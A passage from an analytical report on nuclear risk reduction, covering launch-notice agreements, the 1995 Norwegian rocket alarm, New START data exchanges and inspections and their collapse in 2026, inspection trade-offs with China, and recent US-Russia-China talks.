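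Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the officers on watch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say the reasons are still unknown. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, well away from Russia, after about 24 minutes.

Accounts differ on how close this came to a Russian launch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call it perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far. They write that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert and spent several minutes discussing with his commanders whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" with which they could authorise a launch. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time.

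Yeltsin was probably not close to ordering a launch. Russian officers were tracking one rocket, with no sign of launches from the American missile fields, and relations with Washington were better than they had been for decades. Opening the briefcase only connects the leadership for a conference. Yeltsin may also have enjoyed talking about the incident because his army was doing badly in Chechnya. The alarm evidently went further up the chain of command than Petrov's in 1983, but the surviving accounts do not show that anyone at the top believed Russia was under attack. A similar radar track would have been more dangerous in a year when relations were worse, such as 2022.

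Norway gave weeks of notice, but it did not help because the message went to the wrong ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian risk reduction centre. That is plausible, because the centre is part of the defence ministry, although its staff would still have had to pass the notice on to the radar crews. The 1988 agreement would not have helped, because it covers strategic missiles and this was a research rocket launched by a country that had not signed it.

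### The joint data centre that never opened

The rocket added to American and Russian interest in sharing data from their missile warning systems. Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in principle to do this in September 1998. Over New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together in Colorado, in case the millennium bug disrupted their computers. In June 2000, Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

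Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to staff the center day and night, with 62 more Russians in support. Each country would report the launches its own satellites and radars detected, beginning with American and Russian long-range missiles and later adding shorter-range missiles and other countries' launches. A Russian officer with an unexplained track could have checked it against American data within minutes. That data would have provided much more than a launch notice, which covers only what the sender intends to do. A second memorandum, signed that December, would have added notices before and after launches of space rockets and most ballistic missiles.

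The two governments never carried out either plan. Bush, who took office in 2001, gave priority to missile defence, and officials argued over funding, Russian taxes and who would pay for any damage. Russia would not start the wider notices while the United States planned missile defences in Europe. Talks resumed under Barack Obama but failed, and both sides gave up after Russia broke the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

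Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements about a shared worry tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. The record supports them, but it also suggests that the real obstacle in Moscow was that each side came to see the project as a bargaining chip in the argument over missile defence. The two militaries had opened the temporary centre in Colorado on time when both wanted it, so without that dispute they might also have overcome the tax and liability problems in Moscow.

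### What China tells Russia

China often tests its long-range missiles towards the north and north-east, in the direction of Russia. Putin told Bush in April 2008 that Russia's foreign minister was working hard to get an agreement on advance notice of launches, and Russia and China signed one on 13 October 2009.

The agreement covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km that either country launches in the other's general direction, along with space rockets. Notice must arrive between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch and stays valid for 14 days. The launching country sends a second message within 48 hours of the launch. The two sides meet at least once a year to discuss how the agreement is working. In December 2020 they extended it to 16 December 2030.

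The agreement allowed each side to leave one launch unannounced in the first five years, and has allowed two a year since then. This exemption protects secrecy. It also gives Russian officers less reason to panic at an unannounced Chinese launch, because the launch may simply be exempt. But it makes the notices less useful for telling a test from an attack. Everything the two governments exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often either has used the exemption or whether it has complied with the rest of the agreement.

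Geography also matters less than it did in 2009. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway round the earth in orbit and could reach Russia from a direction the agreement does not cover.

### What China told Washington in 2024 and 2026

China has no comparable duty to notify the United States of launches. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980, and said that it had informed "relevant countries". Press reports named the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Japan's place on that list is doubtful, because its government said at the time that it had received only a warning about falling space debris. French Polynesia, near the impact area, complained that nobody had told it. Exactly how far ahead China notified Washington does not appear to be public. American officials welcomed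 the notice as a step towards a regular arrangement.

In the next test, on 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine launched a missile that landed in the southern Pacific. Perry World House counts it as China's third missile test in that ocean. A State Department spokesperson said the notice came only hours ahead and lacked details that established nuclear powers normally provide (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). Japan, Australia and New Zealand also criticised the launch, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026).

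In August an American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had given "two hours' notice at best" and had not warned every country that might be affected. ChinaTechNews' *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) also reports that the Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, replied that China had notified the United States and others in advance and had acted responsibly. As reported, he did not say how far in advance. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and the governments seem to disagree mainly about how much notice is enough. The United States and 40 other countries signed a statement committing to give advance notice of such launches.

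Two hours is four times as long as the missile's flight, so a notice could reach American warning officers in time if it went straight to a centre with someone on duty, but probably not if it went through an embassy. Two hours is too short for ships and aircraft to get into position to observe the test. Beijing may have wanted to give enough time for a warning but too little for observation, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The missing details are harder to justify, because warning officers need a launch area and an impact area to compare with what they see.

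Alberque and colleagues offer several reasons why China has avoided a standing agreement with Washington:

- Notices could help American intelligence to observe the tests.
- China seldom tests towards the United States, and American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory.
- Regular notices would draw attention to the number of Chinese tests. In 2021 China launched more ballistic missiles in tests than the rest of the world put together.
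- Chinese officials fear that reducing the risks would encourage American forces to take more of them, the same objection that they raise to hotlines.

The intelligence argument is weaker for tests over the ocean than for tests inside China. A copy of the 1988 agreement would cover both. For ocean tests, China already publishes warnings of danger zones to pilots and sailors, which any foreign navy can read. China does not state in them that the hazard is a missile, but an analyst can often guess. An agreement on the Russian model, limited to missiles flying towards the other country, would require China to announce very few launches. It would reveal little, and it would cover the launches most likely to alarm the United States.

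The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States has also proposed that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include Britain and France, exchange launch notices. By May 2026 the five had not reached a consensus.

### Accidents at reactors

A reactor accident can spread radioactive material across a border. In a war, the other side may mistake the accident for an attack or accuse its enemy of staging it. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine are parties.

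A government must immediately report a nuclear accident if it releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could significantly affect another country. This duty covers accidents at civil and military reactors, fuel plants and waste stores. The government must report what happened, when and where, either directly to the countries at risk or through the IAEA, and then add details such as the probable cause, the weather, radiation readings and how the release may develop. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said that they will report those voluntarily.

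The convention is poorly suited to the war in Ukraine. It requires the state with jurisdiction or control over a nuclear plant to report an accident there. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Europe's largest, in March 2022, so Russia has physical control of the plant while Ukraine has legal jurisdiction. Each accuses the other of attacking it. The convention also relies on the reporting government wanting to explain an accident, and it gives nobody the power to establish who fired a shell.

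None of the damage known by late 2025 had caused a significant release across a border, so the convention's central duty had not really applied. Ukraine's regulator has still reported to the IAEA since the first day of the invasion, and the agency has published regular updates. The agency's inspectors, stationed at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022, have proved more useful than the convention because they can report what they see, although Russian forces restrict their movements. When the plant lost outside electricity for a month in autumn 2025, the agency helped arrange local ceasefires so that crews could repair the power lines.

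Inspectors also checked Russia's "dirty bomb" allegation of October 2022. Kyiv invited the IAEA to the places Russia had named, and within two weeks the agency reported that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Moscow and Kyiv had given opposite accounts. Outsiders had little reason to trust either, and the inspections gave them better evidence.

### Which notices still arrive

Much of the traffic between the two centres used to consist of notices under New START, the treaty that required the United States and Russia to report changes in their nuclear forces. In 2022 the American centre exchanged about 5,000 messages with all its partners, about two-fifths of them under that treaty. Russia stopped sending those notices in early 2023, and the United States stopped a few months later.

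The older agreements do not depend on New START.

| Event | Agreement | Notice due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US or Russian long-range missile launch | 1988 | At least 24 hours before | In force, apparently followed |
| US or Russian heavy-bomber exercise | 1989 | At least 14 days before, once a year | In force |
| Accident with a US or Russian nuclear weapon | 1971 | Immediately | In force |
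| Chinese or Russian launch towards the other | 2009 | At least 24 hours before | In force until December 2030 |
| Reactor accident that may affect another country | 1986 | Immediately | In force for all three |
| Chinese test over the Pacific | None with Washington | None | Hours at most in July 2026 |

Russia kept giving notice of launches when relations with the United States were very bad. In October 2022, within days of the dirty bomb call, it told Washington in advance about its annual nuclear exercise, which includes missile launches. In November 2024 it also gave notice before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it sent the message half an hour before the launch. The Oreshnik's range is too short for the 1988 agreement to clearly apply, and the launch was an attack, so Moscow was using the channel to tell Washington that the missile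 was not aimed at the United States or its allies.

When Putin put his nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" in the first days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States postponed a missile test instead of giving notice and going ahead with it.

The United States and Russia have likely continued to notify each other of missile launches since New START expired in February 2026, but the evidence is indirect. Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices have continued because neither side has accused the other of stopping. Each would have good reason to complain if the notices had stopped. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Russian officials have repeated their commitment to them. A public record of a particular notice sent since February would be better proof, but both governments keep most of these notices confidential.

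There appears to be no public figure for how many staff remain at the risk reduction centre in Washington to receive these notices. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, described a plan to cut the State Department's US-based staff by 15%. That July the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees, according to Lee, in *State Department is firing over 1300 employees under Trump administration plan*. The 1987 agreement requires the United States to keep a working centre but lets it decide how many staff work there. A bill before Congress in 2026, H.R. 8086, would write the centre into American law.

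## Data exchanges and inspections under arms control treaties

Unlike launch notices, which each cover a single missile launch, the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow let each government track the other's entire long-range force and inspect parts of it in person. Inspections stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023. New START, the last of the treaties, expired on 5 February 2026.

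Information from data exchanges and inspections is most useful years before a crisis, when governments plan their forces, and is of little use to a warning officer with ten minutes to decide. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States sped up its own missile programme. The CIA cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961, after it received the first good satellite photographs, but by then the American build-up was well under way.

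### What each treaty let the other side see

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to a five-year freeze on the number of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the 1972 talks succeeded because each side could by then count the other's silos by satellite, without needing permission. SALT did not limit the number of warheads, which satellites could not count. Both countries later put several warheads on each missile, adding thousands in all.

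The talks also changed what Soviet officials would disclose. In the first round, the Americans supplied the figures for both sides' forces. For the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never came into force, the Soviet delegation supplied its own. By one well-known account, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semyonov said that this had repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while inspectors watched. START, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and added a large database and many more inspections.

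| Agreement | In force | Main limits | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I freeze | 1972–1977 | Long-range missile launchers | Satellites |
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and data; inspections until 2001 |
| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads, by a counting rule, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data and nine types of inspection |
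| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data and two types of inspection |

START's counting rule assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many each missile carried. The resulting total was an upper limit that could be far above the real number. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the rule credited the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the true figure below 2,200. New START replaced the rule with a count of the warheads actually on the missiles.

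### How far the treaties explain the fall in warheads

The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. Today the American and Russian stockpiles are roughly 3,700 and 4,400. The dates suggest that the treaties don't explain the whole fall. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, from about 22,000 to about 11,000, and START came into force only in December 1994.

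Much of that early fall in stockpiles came from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each pledged to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without any inspections. Their armies no longer faced each other across Germany and had little use for nuclear artillery shells, and Russia could not afford to replace its ageing missiles. The treaties never capped total stockpiles, and even the INF Treaty let both sides keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

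New START did little to reduce Russian forces. When it took effect in February 2011, Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already under the treaty's limits on both, and the United States had 1,800 on 882, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. In the last figures the two countries exchanged, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, slightly more than at the start, and the United States declared 1,420 on 659. The treaty reduced American forces and stopped Russia from adding many weapons, but its main benefit to both countries was that each knew what the other had.

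### How New START's checks worked together

New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, which is the main reason official totals were a few hundred below independent estimates.

The checks started with declarations twice a year, in which each government stated its total number of deployed warheads and how many were on missiles at each base. Each government also gave every missile and bomber a permanent serial number, called a unique identifier. If a missile was in a launch canister, the number appeared on both its first stage and the canister. If inspectors found a missile in a shed that the database listed in a silo a thousand kilometres away, they knew something was wrong.

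Between declarations, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains that this helped with warheads too, because when a missile went into storage, or a submarine into long maintenance, the warheads it had carried came off the deployed total. American analysts could follow these small movements from one declaration to the next and look for them in satellite pictures.

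Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites, test ranges and plants for destroying old missiles. A government that lied about its warheads therefore had to keep the lie consistent with its serial numbers, its notices, the satellite pictures and whichever missile the inspectors chose. A joint commission dealt with disputes.

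By 1 February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged 25,449 notifications and 42 sets of data, according to official totals in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported the same number of inspections in 2020, but only 19,852 notifications. The two governments therefore exchanged about 5,600 more notifications after inspections had stopped.

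Some American critics thought that New START gave up too much of START's verification. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, subtitled "Potemkin Village Verification", argued that only two of START's methods had survived relatively intact. The United States did lose its permanent post outside Russia's main missile factory, where monitors had counted mobile missiles as they came out. The serial numbers partly made up for this, but only if Russia numbered every missile it built. On deployed warheads, New START was plainly better than START, because inspectors compared an exact declared number with what they saw.

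### Counting the warheads on one missile

In August 2011, ten Russian inspectors came to Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, which had 24 hours' notice. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out in detail what happens on such a visit. For example, an American team might inspect a Russian base with ten missiles in silos, where Russia has declared 36 warheads.

1. The Americans name the base within four hours of landing at an agreed airport. Within another hour the base must stop certain work. Its crews may not take missiles away, open closed silo doors or start adding or removing warheads.
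2. At the base, the Russians declare the load of each missile: six carry four warheads and four carry three. The Americans choose one missile, in silo 7, with a declared load of three.
3. At the silo, they compare its coordinates on a satellite receiver with those in the database, to be sure that it is the right one.
4. From within about 50 metres, they watch the door open. They keep the silo in view while the Russians take off the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and they follow the vehicle that carries it away.
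5. The Russians may prepare the front section out of sight and put a cover over each warhead to hide its design. The Americans first examine the covers and the empty room, and then watch or seal the exits.
6. Each inspector has up to 15 minutes, at no more than five metres, to count the covered shapes. Three would match the declaration. Four would mean that it was false.

The front section may also hold an object that the Russians say is not a warhead, such as a decoy. They can prove this with a neutron detector, since a nuclear warhead gives off neutrons. The escorts set a threshold by averaging two background readings taken at least 50 metres away and adding four times the square root of that average. If the background is 100 counts, the threshold is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. The object passes if its two readings average 140 or less. Random variation would make a non-nuclear object fail only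 about once in 30,000 tests.

Such covers caused trouble under START. The U.S. Defense Department's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) records that the United States had to hold a demonstration to settle doubts about whether its submarine missiles carried more than eight warheads each. New START's rules on measuring and displaying covers dealt with the same problem.

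Inspectors checked only one missile at a time, but they chose it after the base had declared its numbers. In 2022 Russia had about 470 deployed missiles. Suppose it had secretly added one warhead to every tenth missile, or 47 warheads, 3% of its warhead limit. A year's ten random checks would find at least one false declaration with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and two years of checks would raise this to 88%. If Russia had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, a year's checks would find it about 10% of the time, but the five extra warheads would hardly be worth the risk of getting caught.

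### How New START came apart

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. Washington asked to resume them in August 2022, six months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, and Russia immediately declared all its sites temporarily exempt. Moscow argued that Western visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States. Washington replied that nothing prevented them from coming, and that the treaty's exemption was meant for specific problems at individual sites. The two sides could have settled such a complaint in the joint commission, but that November Russia called off a commission meeting four days before it was due to start.

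Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he said Russia would not resume until Washington ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks. The first condition in particular had nothing to do with how the treaty worked. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending the data and notices. The United States followed within months with what it called reversible countermeasures, but still published its totals in May.

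By January 2025 the State Department could no longer say whether Russia was keeping to the treaty's warhead limit. It had high confidence that Russia had not breached the limit on a large scale in 2024, but thought that Russia might have gone over by a small number for part of the year. Russia's last declared total was one warhead below the limit, so a single submarine returning from maintenance could have put it over. Such an excess would have mattered very little militarily, but the possibility gave American opponents of the treaty a fair reason to say that Russia might be in breach.

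In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer would not have restored inspections or data exchanges. Donald Trump said in October that it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). On 4 February the Russian foreign ministry said Washington was deliberately ignoring its ideas. The treaty expired the next day. Hours later Trump called it "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and said experts should work on a new, modernised treaty, according to DW (2026).

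Accounts differ on whether the United States refused the offer or never answered it. Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty lapsed without a response, while news agencies treated Trump's post as a rejection. Both descriptions are fair, because the post came after the deadline and was not a formal reply. Lewis and Stein (2026) mention in *(Just Like) New START is Over* reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which American officials denied.

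Moscow and the treaty's American opponents give similar explanations for Washington's refusal. The opponents said the limits left the United States too few deployed weapons to deter both Russia and China, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START deployment* (2026). Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington wanted to be free to use its capacity to add warheads quickly (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026)). Gatilov left out Russia's part in the collapse, which was to end the checks three years before the United States let the limits lapse. Without a way to count warheads, a one-year pledge would have been worth much less than the 2011 treaty, though it would still have given each president a public limit to be held to.

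### What satellites cannot show

Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Of the 1,420 warheads in the last American declaration, 396 were on land-based missiles with one each and 43 were counted for bombers. That leaves 981 on 220 submarine missiles, or between four and five each. The submarine missiles can carry at least eight each, and the land-based ones were built for three. Fully loaded, the same missiles could carry about 2,950 warheads instead of 1,377, a difference that satellites cannot show. The United States has roughly 1,900 warheads in storage, though not all of them fit these missiles.

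Loading extra warheads onto American missiles would take months or years, and a Russian planner might see some of the work. But without declarations or inspections, the planner has no agreed starting figure. Underestimating the threat is more dangerous than overestimating it, so the safe course is to assume that the missiles carry more warheads than they did in 2022. An American planner has the same reason to assume this about Russian missiles, and each side may then add warheads to match additions that the other has not made.

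DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported in September that there was no sign of the United States or Russia deploying extra warheads or launchers. This is good evidence about launchers but weaker evidence about warheads, since a few dozen more warheads might leave no sign that outsiders could see.

In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) expects the pressure to come from China, whose build-up has no clear endpoint. In his account, the United States would respond first by putting more warheads on existing missiles and later by building more missiles and bombers, and Russia would follow. Such increases are hard to stop once governments have planned and paid for them.

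### Enough openness to verify, too much to be safe

Countries rarely agree to inspections, which is puzzling if inspections prevent such races. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors also see things that would help their own country win a war. They think the usual answer, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere.

In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. The promise holds only if the chance of catching a cheat is high enough. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a secret build-up has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year. Success is worth 100 to the cheater, the attempt costs 1, and the deal is worth 20 to a state that keeps it. The expected gain from cheating is then 10 − 1 = 9. The cheater loses the deal if the build-up succeeds, because everybody then knows about it,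 or if it fails and the other side detects it. If *d* is the chance of detection, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*). This loss outweighs the gain if *d* is at least 39%. If success were worth only 50, the threshold would fall to 11%.

There is also an upper limit on how much inspections can reveal. The more the inspecting state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose inspections reach that point once they are thorough enough to catch 30% of cheating. If the deal requires catching 39%, no inspection scheme can satisfy both sides, but if it requires only 11%, any scheme that catches between 11% and 30% would work.

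In the INF talks, negotiators moved from the first situation to the second. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. From 1986 the Americans proposed monitoring a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals wanted secrecy mostly to avoid embarrassment. The two governments reached a deal partly because the proposed inspections were narrower and partly because they had reassessed how much secrecy they needed.

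Obstructing inspections can encourage miscalculation, as it did in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in his last years in power, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service. He had reasonable grounds for this secrecy, because inspectors could also learn there how to help overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

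### Does the trade-off explain Chinese secrecy?

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for a state that controls its press, keeps its weapons at military sites and has many other secrets near them. China fits this description well. Its smaller arsenal also worsens the trade-off in two ways. A hundred hidden warheads would add 16% to China's stockpile but only about 2% to Russia's, so a limit on China would need closer checking. China would also have fewer weapons left after an attack, so each one that inspectors helped an enemy find would matter more.

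Had China joined New START, it would have had to disclose the coordinates of every silo, which silos were empty, and maps of the buildings and roads used by its mobile missiles. The coordinates would reveal little, since commercial satellites have already found China's new silo fields. Identifying the empty silos would reveal more. Lewis's figures imply that China has about 150 more intercontinental missile launchers than missiles to put in them. If these are silos, an attacker who cannot tell which are empty and aims two warheads at each would waste 300 warheads. China also keeps most of its warheads in storage, so counting them would mean opening the storage sites to inspectors, which no US-Russian treaty ever did. Lewis thinks that verifying a cut in stockpiles would take inspections beyond any that China has accepted.

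China accepts inspections where less is at stake. It has received international chemical weapons inspectors since the late 1990s. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit troops near their borders, exchange data and allow inspections, but the agreement left out strategic missile forces. The theory would predict this pattern from a government that fears for its deterrent, and the pattern counts against the view that Beijing simply rejects verification.

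Chinese officials make two other arguments. One is that the countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut first. This argument is about fairness and would hold even if inspections were harmless. The other is that intentions matter more than numbers, and that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first already makes its intentions clear. China could repeat that promise whatever its intentions, but it was fairly believable because others could partly observe how China stored its warheads. As China changes how it stores them, outsiders have less reason to rely on the promise and more reason to want figures on its arsenal.

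The survival argument should also weaken with time, because a larger force with more submarines and mobile missiles is harder to destroy. China has so far expanded its force without becoming more open. Secrecy may have other uses, such as keeping Washington unsure how large the force will become. Or the build-up may simply be half finished, which is when a government has most reason to hide its plans.

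Lewis's proposal would help distinguish between these explanations. He suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers, verified only by satellite. China would have about 642 even if it loaded every launcher. It could make the pledge without admitting inspectors or saying which silos are empty, so fear of exposing its missiles to attack would be a poor reason to refuse. The pledge would not limit warheads, so much of the worst-case planning would continue.

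## Official nuclear talks and what blocks them

A three-way pledge like Lewis's, a launch-notice agreement between Washington and Beijing, and a successor to New START would all need negotiators. No agreement now obliges Washington to hold regular nuclear talks with Moscow or Beijing. Unlike a launch notice, each round of talks takes place only if leaders on both sides approve it. Either government can end the talks by not setting a date for the next meeting.

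### How talks start and stop

Leaders usually start official talks. In June 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva and told their officials to open a strategic stability dialogue to prepare for future arms control and risk reduction. Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, led the delegations that July and September. Early rounds like these are largely spent deciding what to discuss. Washington wanted to cover every Russian warhead, including the short-range ones that no treaty had limited, while Moscow wanted to include missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. In September they agreed to set up two groups of experts. One would cover "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title vague enough to let each side raise its own concerns.

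By the third meeting, on 10 January 2022, Russia had massed troops around Ukraine and published draft treaties that would have barred NATO from taking in new members. In a written reply later that month, which the Spanish newspaper El País published, Washington offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that US missile defence sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, if Russia opened two of its own missile bases in return. The offer addressed a specific Russian fear, and Moscow could have tested it without giving up much. Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks after the reply, and Washington broke off the dialogue.

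Since then, Washington and Moscow have each wanted talks mostly when the other did not. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered to discuss nuclear risks and a successor to New START without preconditions. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, rejected the offer in January 2024 because of Western support for Ukraine. By 2026 Moscow had offered to keep New START's limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, nevertheless said on 17 November that Moscow and Washington should discuss arms control urgently, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

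The United States and Russia could still exchange warnings without the dialogue. In November 2022, CIA director William Burns met the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Ankara to warn him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Intelligence chiefs can deliver such a warning, but they are less suited to working out a data exchange, which takes lawyers, weapons experts and many months.

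### One meeting with Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their only recent formal meeting on arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023, about a week before Biden and Xi Jinping met in California. Mallory Stewart of the State Department and Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese foreign ministry led the two sides. The Americans asked about China's build-up and suggested practical steps, such as notices of missile launches. American officials later complained that Beijing had given them no substantive answer. In February 2024 China proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty in which they promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another.

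In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of a second round, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The grievance was real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had also approved arms sales to Taiwan in the months before the November 2023 meeting, and China still attended. Chinese officers also continued the maritime safety talks after July. Beijing seems to have given up the talks it valued least, at a time when doing so would show its anger over Taiwan.

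### Five powers at one table

The United States, Russia and China have discussed nuclear weapons since 2009 in meetings with Britain and France that diplomats call the P5 process. The five countries take turns chairing the meetings. Their officials explain their nuclear doctrines to each other, and they have compiled a glossary of nuclear terms in their languages. A glossary is useful because the Chinese word usually translated as "deterrence", *weishe*, can also cover forcing an opponent to do something. An American who talks about strengthening deterrence may therefore sound more threatening to Chinese officials than intended.

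Officials continued to hold these meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States hosted a round in Cairo in June 2023, and China became chair the following year. The meetings may have continued partly because attending requires no concessions and all five states want to show countries without nuclear weapons that they are doing something about their own arsenals. The fact that nobody has to concede anything also helps explain why the meetings have achieved little. The five have not even agreed to exchange launch notices.

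### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Donald Trump met at a villa in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Xinhua's English text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has a short preamble and four points. The presidents support reform of the United Nations, plan to produce more refined petroleum and warn the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. The last point covers nuclear weapons in two sentences.

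The presidents "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promise that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This wording is firmer than that on petroleum, which they only "plan" to produce. But the text contains no date, place or agenda, and does not specify whether ministers or junior officials will attend. It sets no limits on weapons and does not mention hotlines, launch notices or inspections. Because the dialogue also covers proliferation, the three countries could spend much of it on other countries' weapons.

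Xinhua's Chinese text matches the English on all these points, but Chinese has no articles, so the promise could mean a single conversation or a long series. The Russian wording, as Kommersant quotes it, uses a verb form that normally describes a continuing activity. A diplomat who wants regular meetings could cite the Russian wording, but the declaration is not binding.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same sentence about nuclear war in their joint statement in Geneva in November 1985. They also promised not to seek military superiority and instructed experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. Less than two years later, the two governments signed the agreement that set up the centres. The five powers repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022 and added that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another. The Shenzhen declaration has the least substance of the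 three texts because it includes neither the 1985 instruction to experts nor the 2022 assurance about targeting.

The sentence by itself is very weak evidence of what a government intends. Putin endorsed it in January 2022 and still made nuclear threats over Ukraine eight weeks later. An assignment to experts is easier to check, because after a few months it is clear whether they have met.

### How the three governments described it

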